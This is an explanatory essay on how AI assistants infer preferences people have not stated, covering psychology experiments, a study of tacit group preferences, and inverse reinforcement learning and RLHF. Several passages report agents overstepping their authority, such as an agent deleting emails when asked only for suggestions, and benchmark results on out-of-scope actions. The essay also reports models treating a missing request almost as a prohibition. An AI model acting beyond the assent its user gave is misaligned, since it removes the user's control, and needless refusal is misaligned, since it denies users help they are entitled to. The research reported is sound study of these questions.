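# Inferring preferences people cannot articulate, and when acting on them is legitimate

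## What does it mean to act on a preference a person has not expressed?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from evidence other than a direct request. Families do this for one another, as do shops and advertisers with their customers. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can send messages, edit files and spend money, raise a new difficulty because the system that infers a preference can now also act on it. Economics, psychology, moral philosophy and law all study the subject, but they do not all mean the same thing by "preference", so it helps to define the terms using a single case.

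Ruth works full time. Over the last two weeks she ordered takeaway on eight of the ten weekday evenings and cooked on the other two, but she says she wants to cook more. The AI assistant on her phone has her address, payment card and order history, and can order food without asking her. It is half past six on a Thursday and she has said nothing about dinner.

Most of this is already available in commercial products. Axios' *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping* (2026) reports that Uber's Cart Assistant fills a grocery cart partly from a user's past orders, and that the user can then edit the cart. Alexa+, Amazon's conversational assistant, takes a takeaway order by voice and shows a full summary of the cart before the purchase. Both products let the customer check the cart before buying, but Ruth's assistant could place the order without that check.

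A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and compares at least two things. Liking Thai food counts as a preference only if it means liking it better than something else, such as an omelette. The definition does not require the person to be aware of the ranking or able to state it.

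Her stated preference, what she says she wants when asked, is to cook more. Her revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants, assuming people choose what they prefer. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but the practice of inferring preferences from choices survives. In the simplest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, X counts as at least as good as Y if the person chose X from some set that also contained Y.

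Applied literally, this implies that Ruth is indifferent, because her choices on eight evenings make takeaway at least as good as cooking and her choices on the other two make cooking at least as good as takeaway. Nobody who had watched her for a fortnight would agree. To conclude that she prefers takeaway, an analyst has to add an assumption, for instance that the two evenings were slips or that they were a different kind of evening. Her choices also depend on her beliefs. If she thought the fridge was empty, her order is weak evidence of how she ranks cooking.

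Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of a preference after informed thought, free of manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what this takes. Richard Arneson's account appeals to the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation with all the relevant information, "in a calm mood, while thinking clearly and making no reasoning errors". Ruth's stated wish to cook may not be the preference she would endorse, and her takeaways may not be lapses. On a quiet Sunday, with her bank statement in front of her, she might decide that cooking matters to her and that she would like some help with it, or she might equally decide that a curry and an hour on the sofa are worth the money and that the wish to cook was really her mother's.

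An alignment target is the thing an AI system is meant to serve. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) is the usual source for the list of candidates. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists them as instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. On Thursday evening, these targets lead to different actions. An assistant aligned to instructions does nothing, since Ruth has given none. One aligned to revealed preferences orders her usual curry. One aligned to what she would endorse has to find that out first, and might suggest a twenty-minute recipe in the meantime. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue for a different target, the norms that fit a system's social role. On that view, the assistant should start from what a good assistant trusted with someone's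 card would feel free to do.

### Five kinds of unarticulated preference

"She can't say what she wants" runs together at least five situations, and a question to the person does something different in each.

Often a person could state a preference but has not. Ruth hates coriander, but nobody has asked her. A taxi passenger would like the window open but has not mentioned it. An AI could learn either preference by asking a question that takes a few seconds, so guessing saves the person only those seconds.

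A tacit preference is stable and shows in a person's judgements, but she cannot put it into words. Ruth has tried five Thai restaurants, always goes back to the same one and has no idea why. People choose the best photograph of themselves from a batch of twenty much the same way. Asking "what do you like about it?" may well produce a plausible reason that had little to do with the choice, a well-known problem with self-report in psychology. It is better to ask "this one or that one?", because she can judge the options without having to explain her judgement.

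Sometimes a person has not yet formed a preference. A couple who have never thought about the colour of their hallway, for example, do not have a hidden favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Thought can close the first kind in only one way, so the answer was in some sense already there. The second kind could close in several ways, and the outcome is "genuinely undetermined". In these cases, asking the question helps create the answer, and the result is a constructed preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes the general claim that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". It cites experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when it was described by its survival rates than by the equivalent death rates. If Ruth has never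 considered meal kits and says yes when the assistant offers to set them up, her answer reflects the assistant's wording as well as her own inclinations.

Language models have handled gaps in people's stated preferences badly. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and three contemporary models rankings and asked them questions that the rankings could not settle. When neither of two bundles beat the other item by item, all four models almost always favoured the bundle containing the single best item, even when it held one item and the other held twenty. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Newer models may do better, but the error is awkward in an assistant because an observer cannot tell whether the assistant has discovered a preference or invented one.

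Ruth is probably ambivalent, meaning that she has reasons both for and against the same option. She can easily explain that she is tired and takeaway would let her rest, and that she also likes the idea of being someone who cooks. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, with immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values that coexist and sometimes conflict. Ruth has not settled how to weigh her reasons. If asked on Sunday afternoon which she wants, she will probably say cooking, but if asked at half past six on Thursday, she will probably say takeaway. It is more useful to ask about her reasons on each side and let her weigh them. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method for resolving ambivalence through a person's own reasons for change, is largely a set of techniques for doing this.

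The hardest cases are preferences that a person does not know about or rejects. A manager believes he welcomes disagreement, but he promotes the people who agree with him. If asked whether he prefers agreement, he will sincerely deny it. His denial is poor evidence against the inference, but good evidence that he has not agreed to anyone acting on it. A woman who gave up smoking ten years ago still wants a cigarette at parties. She knows this and chooses not to act on it. If asked, she will say that she wants one and that nobody should give her one.

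Ruth's eight takeaways fit any of the five. Her oven may have broken three weeks ago and the assistant never asked, or she may not realise that she has never enjoyed cooking. The assistant would infer "prefers takeaway on work nights" in every case, and it cannot tell from her order history alone which case is hers.

### Four uses of an inference

If an assistant correctly infers a preference that a person has not expressed, it can leave the inference unused, tell the person about it, let it shape an answer, or act on it outside the conversation.

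Most people seem not to mind much when a system stores an inference about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that made inferences about people from their own ChatGPT histories, and had 18 regular users rate 215 of these inferences. The users rated 77.2% as accurate and were comfortable on average. But of the 166 accurate inferences, they judged 23 not worth the system having, and 15 made them uncomfortable. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to "remember stuff about family". An agent can also overstep while gathering evidence, before it has inferred anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise an agent through a scripted day, in which the agent's oversteps included reading bank activity to help with a trip budget.

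Voicing the inference would mean telling Ruth that she has ordered in eight times in two weeks and asking whether she wants to carry on like that. She can then correct the inference, and if she had not noticed the pattern, this may be her only chance to consider it. One of the ChatGPT users said the tool was "surfacing a lot of things that maybe I wouldn't have been aware of". Such a remark can also hurt her or influence her decision. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, and some of them wanted it to "leave the decision to the human".

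An assistant can also shape its answer around an inferred preference without mentioning it. Ruth asks for dinner ideas, gets four restaurants and one recipe, and never learns why. She cannot dispute an inference she cannot see, so this is not necessarily milder than voicing the inference, even though the assistant has made no personal remark. A participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues said "that's when it gets creepy" about a system that changes how it talks to a person, and minded visible, advertisement-style recommendations less.

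Acting on an inferred preference charges her card, sends a driver to her door and decides her evening for her. The same 18 users were less comfortable with inferences being used this way. On a five-point scale, their comfort averaged 3.75 for the AI platform using an inference to improve their conversations, 2.58 for advertisers using it to target them, and 2.34 for outside tools using it to take actions for them. Each item paired a use with a recipient, so the low score for action may partly reflect distrust of third parties, and the sample was small, young and at ease with AI. Other evidence supports this pattern, though. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of users' complaints, describes a person who wanted only recommendations but found the agent rewriting the document. It counts 276 complaints about agents that took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, against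 81 about agents that asked needlessly.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

Legitimacy depends on whether the assistant has the standing to act for Ruth in this way. This is a separate question from whether it is right about her or whether the result is good.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case in which an agent correctly infers what a person wants but has no permission to act on it. Emily asks her agent to look through her inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. It makes the list, and also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. Emily checks and finds that the archived messages were low-priority, the deleted ones were promotions, and she has lost nothing she needed. Still, she had asked only for suggestions. In the legal definition the paper quotes, agency arises when one person, the principal,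 "manifests assent" to another acting on her behalf and subject to her control. Correctly predicting what Emily wants does not supply that assent, just as knowing what offer a family would accept for its house does not give a neighbour the right to sell it.

To measure how often agents overstep, Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented incidents and ran four models on them in 24 configurations. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something outside the scope it had been given. On matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9% where the overstep caused direct harm and 20.8% where it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. A safety test that checks only for damage would therefore miss many of these oversteps. The benchmark compares harmful oversteps with harmless ones, which is not quite the same as comparing wrong guesses about what a person wants with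 right ones. It therefore separates an agent's standing to act from the outcome more clearly than from the accuracy of its guess.

Real cases are often less clear than Emily's. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) describes Jack Luo, a student who set up an agent and told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent made him a dating profile and began screening matches. "Yes, I am looking for love," Luo said, so the agent was right about what he wanted, although he did not recognise himself in the profile. It is debatable whether "other platforms" included a dating site.

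Some failures are plain inaccuracy, and we can explain them without a theory of standing. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that an investor's agent put 72 eggs in his grocery cart, though eggs were not on his list, and that he checked the cart out himself.

In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) distinguishes asking for a missing fact ("which of the two files do you mean?") from asking for permission ("may I permanently delete this file?"), and points out that an agent can need permission even when it knows every fact. For example, an assistant that is almost certain Ruth would choose the green curry may still need to ask her before ordering it. Her yes would tell the assistant almost nothing new about her tastes, but it would make the order her decision.

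Not every act needs an explicit request. People bring a colleague coffee without asking, and the colleague is usually pleased. Pochampally tested a similar situation with pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the user had requested the action. In one pair, an agent moves a meeting after the user either tells it to or says only, "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find." When the request was missing, three human annotators' votes for going ahead fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, but the majority still said to act in 8 of the 12 pairs. The ten models treated a missing request almost as a prohibition, and their rates of choosing to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Those rates come from models judging written descriptions of actions. When they had tools and had to do the task themselves, every model stopped to ask less often across the benchmark's matched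 scenarios, and one model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

The votes of three computer-science students suggest that people allow some unrequested help, presumably more when the stakes are low and the act is easy to undo, though three students can't represent the public. A curry is a small thing, and Ruth might be glad of it. But she has said that she wants to cook more. Although that remark does little to predict what she will do tonight, it is a reason not to order unasked, and it would still be one even if the assistant were certain that she was about to order the curry herself.

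## How much of what people want can they put into words?

The simplest way to find out why Ruth always goes back to the same Thai restaurant is to ask her. She will probably have an answer, as most people do when asked why they like something. Psychologists have tested such answers since the 1970s, and the results are less discouraging than their reputation suggests. Computer scientists have recently begun to measure how much of a group's taste written criteria can capture.

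### The reasons people give

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

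Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices from general ideas about what makes a thing good, not from memory of how they chose. In an experiment that supports this, 152 students read versions of a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it predicted much the same. If the first group had found their answer by looking inward, they should have been more accurate than students who were guessing.

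Both authors acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper who says that her pair felt smoother may be reporting quite accurately the impression she judged by, without knowing that the stockings' position had produced it.

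People describe their own preferences much more accurately in some newer and larger studies. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In the main task, each participant made 100 choices between two options, such as homes to rent, that differed on nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the same weights from the choices alone. The two sets of weights correlated at .80 and .86 on average in two studies of homes, and at .57 in a study of films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without such people the averages were still .75, .82 and .52. Other people who saw all of a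 participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

By contrast, a student thesis by Farber (2026) suggests that people are poor at naming what drives their choices. When 471 people chose between foods and said which factor mattered most to them, only 12.9% named the one their choices suggested. Random guessing among the nine factors would match about 11% of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, which is very few for estimating how much each of nine factors mattered, so errors in those estimates may explain some of the mismatch.

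I think the stocking and rental-home findings are compatible, because the two studies tested different things. Every attribute that Morris and colleagues varied was labelled on the screen, whereas nothing drew the stocking shoppers' attention to position. Ruth can probably say how she trades price against delivery time, since the app shows her both. If she tends to order from whichever restaurant the app lists first, she may well not know it.

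### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but it cannot show which shoppers gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who do. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

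In 354 such swaps, participants noticed only 46 (13%) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if we include participants who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different. Most people explained the choice they had not made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as they explained their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, so those reasons cannot have been behind the original choice. But a few participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, so some trace of the original choice survived.

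The researchers called this choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented it as a way to revive Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people cited but no research programme continued. The same laboratory later swapped samples of consumer goods after people had tasted or smelled them. People caught no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the samples were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

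A choice between two strangers' faces has no consequences, and a participant may have had only a faint preference that she forgot as soon as she pointed, so the experiment does not show that people in general don't know what they like. The participants' explanations are more worrying for anyone designing an assistant. If the assistant orders Ruth the wrong curry and asks why she likes it, a fluent answer will not show that it was the curry she wanted.

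### When explaining a preference changes it

Asking people for reasons can also change their preferences. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. According to JoVE, *Consumer Reports* had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45 with the help of seven trained tasters. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about an unrelated decision. The correlation with the experts' ratings was .11 for the students who gave reasons and .55 for the others.

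In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks raise several objections to the jam experiment. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have mixed up the tastes. In a first version of the experiment, students who gave reasons straight after each jam agreed with the experts more closely, but there were only five of them. The students' written reasons also matched their own later ratings well, so the two were at least consistent. Nor is it a mistake to like a jam that experts ranked 44th. Wilson and Schooler found a similar pattern when 243 students chose college courses, but that study also judged the choices by other people's opinions.

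A later experiment, reported in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), let people judge their own choices. Forty-three women students saw two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and then every student chose one to take home. Of those who had not given reasons, 95% took an art poster, compared with 64% of those who had. When an experimenter telephoned about 25 days later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

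Wilson and colleagues suggest that a student can easily say that a cat joke is funny but struggles to say what she likes about a Monet. They think writing down reasons therefore leads her to give too much weight to whatever is easy to say, and that her usual taste returns once the poster is on her wall. This fits the finding that both groups liked their chosen posters about equally at first. But the experimenters reached only six people who had given reasons and chosen a humorous poster, so the evidence about that group is weak.

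These experiments don't justify the general advice to trust one's gut that popular accounts often draw from them. *On making the right choice* tested a related idea, that people choose better after a distraction than after deliberating. Its study of 399 people found no such advantage, and its meta-analysis traced the earlier positive results to small studies. Neither tested the effect of writing down reasons, so they don't support or undermine the jam and poster results. Researchers still disagree about how much factors outside awareness shape decisions. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, criticise the evidence for such influences. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that this evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness behind it, but think there is more of it than Newell and Shanks acknowledge.

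The poster study suggests that people had a stable taste and that explaining it briefly hid it. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a pattern that is harder to explain with a stable ranking. They offered people pairs of bets worth nearly the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safe bet but demanded a higher price to sell the long shot than to sell the safe bet. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the reversals were an artefact of the experiment, but when they repeated it with real money in 1979, the reversals remained.

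If people looked up a ranking in their heads, pricing two bets and choosing between them would give the same order. The usual explanation for why the order can reverse is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the form of the question helps shape it. This applies most clearly when the options are close. If one bet had offered both better odds and a bigger prize, hardly anyone would have reversed their order. Similarly, an assistant that asks Ruth to give each of two restaurants a score out of five may get a different order than if it asks her to pick between them, and neither order has to be her real preference.

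### How much written criteria capture

These experiments all test whether individuals can explain their choices. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks how much of a group's preferences anyone could write down. The question matters commercially because AI companies increasingly train models against written criteria and automatic checks, as well as with reward models trained on human ratings.

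Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven domains: software, mathematics, law, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour. Rather than asking for ratings, the researchers collected decisions people had already made, such as upvotes on a story, a conference's acceptance of a paper or an editor's choice of a press release. They built 42 prediction tasks from these decisions, and 28 have all the results needed to compare fields.

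For each task they built three predictors, each with access to more than the one before.

The first uses only programs. A program might check whether a piece of code passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs. The second adds written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds", and a language model scores each text against them. The third, called the full model, is a language model trained on the texts themselves and people's decisions about them, with the criteria scores as extra input. It can pick up patterns nobody has described.

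The researchers score each predictor by how often it ranks a random winner above a random loser. A coin toss gets .5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. They subtract .5 from both the second predictor's score and the full model's, then divide the first result by the second to get the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture. The remainder is the articulability gap. For upvotes on Reddit stories, the second predictor scores .665 and the full model .792, so the criteria capture .165 / .292, or 57%, and the gap is 43%.

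| What the predictors have to predict | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes on stories | .609 | .665 | .792 | 57% |
| Citations of papers | .695 | .724 | .888 | 58% |
| Votes on mathematics answers | .575 | .640 | .688 | 74% |
| Upvotes on jokes | .634 | .721 | .760 | 85% |
| Votes on programming answers | .638 | .710 | .728 | 92% |

The researchers may have missed some good criteria, so they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet caught. Language models proposed criteria in repeated rounds, and the researchers counted how many proposals in the last round were new. If the search finds the most valuable criteria first, the undiscovered ones can add at most *G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*), where *G* is the improvement from the search so far and *μ* is the share of new proposals in the last round.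 For jokes, the search had raised the score by .032 and 40% of the last proposals were new, which gives a limit of about .02, too little to reach the full model's score. In four other tasks, including the choice of papers for special presentation at a conference, the limit was large enough to close the gap, so the researchers do not count those gaps as tacit.

The formula would miss a rare but extremely valuable criterion, but to close the gap for story upvotes, a single such criterion would have to be worth at least 22 times as much as the best round of the search. Better judges do not seem to close the gap either, since the researchers estimate that an ideal language model scoring the same criteria would improve the result by at most .031.

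The full model could also be relying on superficial features, such as story length, that happen to predict votes. In their strictest check, Spangher and colleagues removed from the model's score everything that such simple features could predict. The model still beat the written criteria in only three of 13 tasks, and in one of those the two were practically tied. For conference acceptance, its score fell from .777 to .654, below the criteria's .668. The researchers consider this check too severe, because a longer story can also be a better one, and they treat the ten failures as uninformative. That is fair, but the remaining evidence for a large gap comes mainly from story upvotes and citations.

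The gap averages 39% for both academic papers and creative writing, and between 11% and 15% for humour, code, public comments on regulations, mathematics and press releases. The paper is confusing about humour. Its introduction groups humour with fiction and academic papers, as fields where criteria capture only 61–85% of preference, but a footnote says jokes can be explained in words. The detailed results support the footnote, because criteria capture a median of 85% of preference in humour, about as much as in code. Programs capture only 30%, so what people like in jokes is easy to describe but hard to check automatically.

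Two people compared texts with large and small gaps and found that those with large gaps tended to be clear, surprising or new. All three qualities have names, but telling a judge to reward novelty does not help much if the judge has not read what everyone else wrote. Gaps were also larger when more people took part in a judgement, which fits the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that groups hold some knowledge collectively and pass it on through participation.

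### What gets lost when the criteria do the choosing

Spangher and colleagues then tested how well the criteria work for selecting texts, using groups of human-written texts from which people had already picked a favourite. The full model found that favourite more often than the written criteria did in 13 of 16 tasks. For citations, its success rate was 17 percentage points higher.

They also had language models write 18 answers to each prompt and ranked the answers with both predictors. On average, the full model's top-ranked answer was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, but the criteria's top-ranked answer was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Choosing by the full model therefore lost less on the written criteria than choosing by the criteria lost on everything else. For a prompt about a necromancer, a scene between a master and an apprentice, full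 of dialogue and escalation, ranked higher under the criteria, while a quiet first-person account with a distinctive voice ranked higher under the full model.

This is the evidence for the paper's claim that emphasising the criteria people can state loses the preferences they can't. The result resembles the poster study, in which easily stated reasons displaced the rest. However, no human judged the generated stories, so the two predictors could both be wrong about them. The researchers also left for future work the more direct test of training a model on the criteria and seeing whether its writing gets worse.

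The numbers measure preferences that a group shares, not how much any one person can put into words. The method groups personal taste with noise, so it would not count Ruth's love of a joke that everyone else hates. The researchers also did not ask the voters or editors to explain themselves. Language models proposed many of the criteria, and the rest came from existing collections. An 85% share for jokes therefore means that a language model can use written criteria to predict most of what the crowd's votes reveal, even if no one in the crowd could state those criteria. An expert in a field might have written better ones. The researchers say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, only that several other explanations do not account for it.

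### Which kinds of preference the studies bear on

Morris and colleagues' participants resemble people who could state a preference but have not. When the options have clear labels, asking people directly takes little effort and usually gets a good answer.

The poster study is the best evidence here about an individual's tacit preferences, because the students' earlier taste seemed to return after they had talked themselves out of it. The gap Spangher and colleagues found is the closest equivalent for a group. Both support asking Ruth which of two options she prefers rather than asking her to explain why.

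Preference reversals are examples of constructed preferences, and so are the stocking choices, since nobody could have had a prior favourite among four identical pairs. Choice blindness could involve either kind of preference. A participant may have had a real taste in faces that she could not describe, or she may have formed a slight preference on the spot and then formed another based on the card in her hand.

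Evidence about preferences people do not know they have is weaker. Nisbett and Wilson recount experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, then sincerely denied that the others had made any difference. These experiments show that people can fail to notice an influence on their behavior, but they do not show that people have hidden wishes.

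None of the studies was about ambivalence. The students in the poster study wrote down what they liked and disliked, but the researchers then measured a single rating and a single choice. Ruth's answers on Sunday and Thursday could look like a preference reversal. But she can give reasons for both, and an assistant that only compared her answers would miss those reasons.

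## How do machines infer preferences from behaviour?

Behavioural inference means working out what Ruth wants from records of what she has done, such as the order history her assistant has. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and a program learns by trial and error to earn the highest total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it.

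To infer preferences from behaviour, an analyst needs a record of what someone did, a range of possible reward functions and an assumption about how people's preferences affect what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a behavioural model. How much the record reveals about someone's preferences depends heavily on this model. A single takeaway order is strong evidence about Ruth's tastes if she always picks what she likes best, but no evidence if she picks at random.

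### Assuming that people choose perfectly

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) introduced the method to AI, taking up a question control engineers had studied since the 1960s. The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* illustrates it with a self-driving car. To write the car's reward function by hand, someone would have to list everything a good driver does and decide exactly how much more weight a pedestrian should get than a stop sign. With inverse reinforcement learning, the programmer records people driving and estimates those weights from the recordings.

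Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Their algorithms search for rewards under which the person's whole course of action earns at least as much as any alternative. The whole course matters because people do many things only for what they lead to. Ruth may not enjoy buying vegetables on Monday, but it lets her cook on Tuesday.

Many reward functions usually pass this test. One that gives every outcome zero always passes, because no behaviour can then beat any other. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and used two rules of thumb to choose among the candidates. They preferred reward functions that made the observed action beat the next best by a wide margin, and ones with small rewards that were zero in most situations. These rules produce a usable answer, but they reflect the researchers' taste in reward functions and add no information about the person.

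A program can also copy behaviour without inferring the rewards behind it, which Sun and van der Schaar (2025) call imitation learning in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. A program that imitated Ruth would order takeaway on four evenings in five wherever she lived. If the assistant knew how she valued rest, price and taste, it could still be useful after she moved to a village with one chip shop. Ng and Russell made the same case for inferring rewards when they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

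The assumption that people choose perfectly fits Ruth poorly. Unless her evenings differ, it implies that she ranks takeaway and cooking equally, as the literal definition of revealed preference did.

### Allowing for mistakes

Researchers soon moved to a model in which people usually pick what they prefer but sometimes do not. They call it the Boltzmann model, after the physicist whose formula it borrows. The probability that a person picks option *x* is

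P(*x*) = exp(β × *r*(*x*)) / the sum of exp(β × *r*(*c*)) over every available option *c*

where *r* is the reward and β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks what they prefer. At β = 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the person almost always picks the best one.

With only two options, the formula implies that the odds of takeaway against cooking equal exp(β × *d*), where *d* is the reward of takeaway minus the reward of cooking. Ruth ordered on eight evenings and cooked on two, so her odds are 4 to 1, and β × *d* equals the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

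If β is 1, *d* is 1.39; if β is 2, *d* is 0.69; and if β is 0.5, *d* is 2.77. The data determine only the product of β and *d*, so a careful chooser with a mild preference for takeaway would produce the same record as a careless chooser with a strong one. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) calls this a "multiplicative scale ambiguity". The overall level of the rewards is also arbitrary, since adding ten to both doesn't change the predicted choices.

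The estimate of 1.39 is also uncertain, because it rests on only ten evenings. Someone with no preference, who tossed a coin each night, would order on eight or more of ten evenings about 5% of the time.

With this model we can at least infer that Ruth prefers takeaway, but only by treating her two evenings of cooking as noise. Those may be the only evenings when she did what she meant to do. If β were −1, *d* would be −1.39, and she would prefer cooking but tend to pick what she does not want. Most researchers rule this out by requiring β to be zero or more, but her behaviour alone cannot justify that restriction.

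An assistant needs only the product to predict Ruth's next order, but it needs β to decide how much to conclude from a single choice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out that many papers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. In the paper's simulations, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

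For example, suppose Ruth prefers cooking by one unit but orders a curry after a bad day. With β at 1, the formula gives that order a 27% chance, so it is only mild evidence against her real preference. With β at 5, the chance is 0.7%, and the assistant would almost rule out her real preference after a single order.

To address this, Ghosal and colleagues measure β first. They gave people a known goal and checked how reliably their responses served it, using four goals and five responses for each. For Ruth, the equivalent might be ordering dinner for a friend whose tastes the assistant already knows. But she might take more care over that order on a Sunday than over her own dinner at half past six on a Thursday.

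### From ratings to a trained assistant

Companies that train language models use the same formula, mostly on pairs of answers. For two options it is known as the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. With β set to 1, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

A difference of 1.39 gives 80%, as it did for Ruth.

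The training process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Sun and van der Schaar describe its usual steps. It begins with a language model that has learned by imitating a large body of text and then examples of good answers. Next, raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer themselves.

Engineers train a reward model on these choices, usually a language model altered to produce a single number for a prompt and an answer. For each rated pair, the training procedure uses the formula to convert the difference between the two scores into a probability for the choice the rater made. It then adjusts the reward model to raise that probability, which lowers a penalty equal to minus the probability's natural logarithm. If the chosen answer scores 1.39 higher than the rejected one, the probability is 80% and the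 penalty is 0.22. If it scores 1.39 lower, the probability is 20% and the penalty is 1.61. After training on many pairs, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

The engineers then freeze the reward model and use it to train the assistant. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how much the assistant changes from its starting model, because the scores are less reliable for answers unlike those the raters saw.

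A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant to make the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. It is based on the same Bradley-Terry formula. Sun and van der Schaar count both methods as inverse reinforcement learning, since both infer an objective from people's choices.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give an unusually detailed account of this process in a commercial product, the AI characters that Meta's users can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. The latest reward model they report matched the annotators' rankings on 75% of pairs from existing conversations and 65% of pairs from live chats, where guessing would get 50%. An earlier model, trained on data up to September 2024, scored 73% on existing conversations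 from its last batch of data but only 57% on those from the next month.

Some of the error comes from the annotators. When three of them judged each pair, training raised the reward model's agreement with a randomly chosen annotator only from 59% to 60%. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised the model's agreement with them from 67% to 71%.

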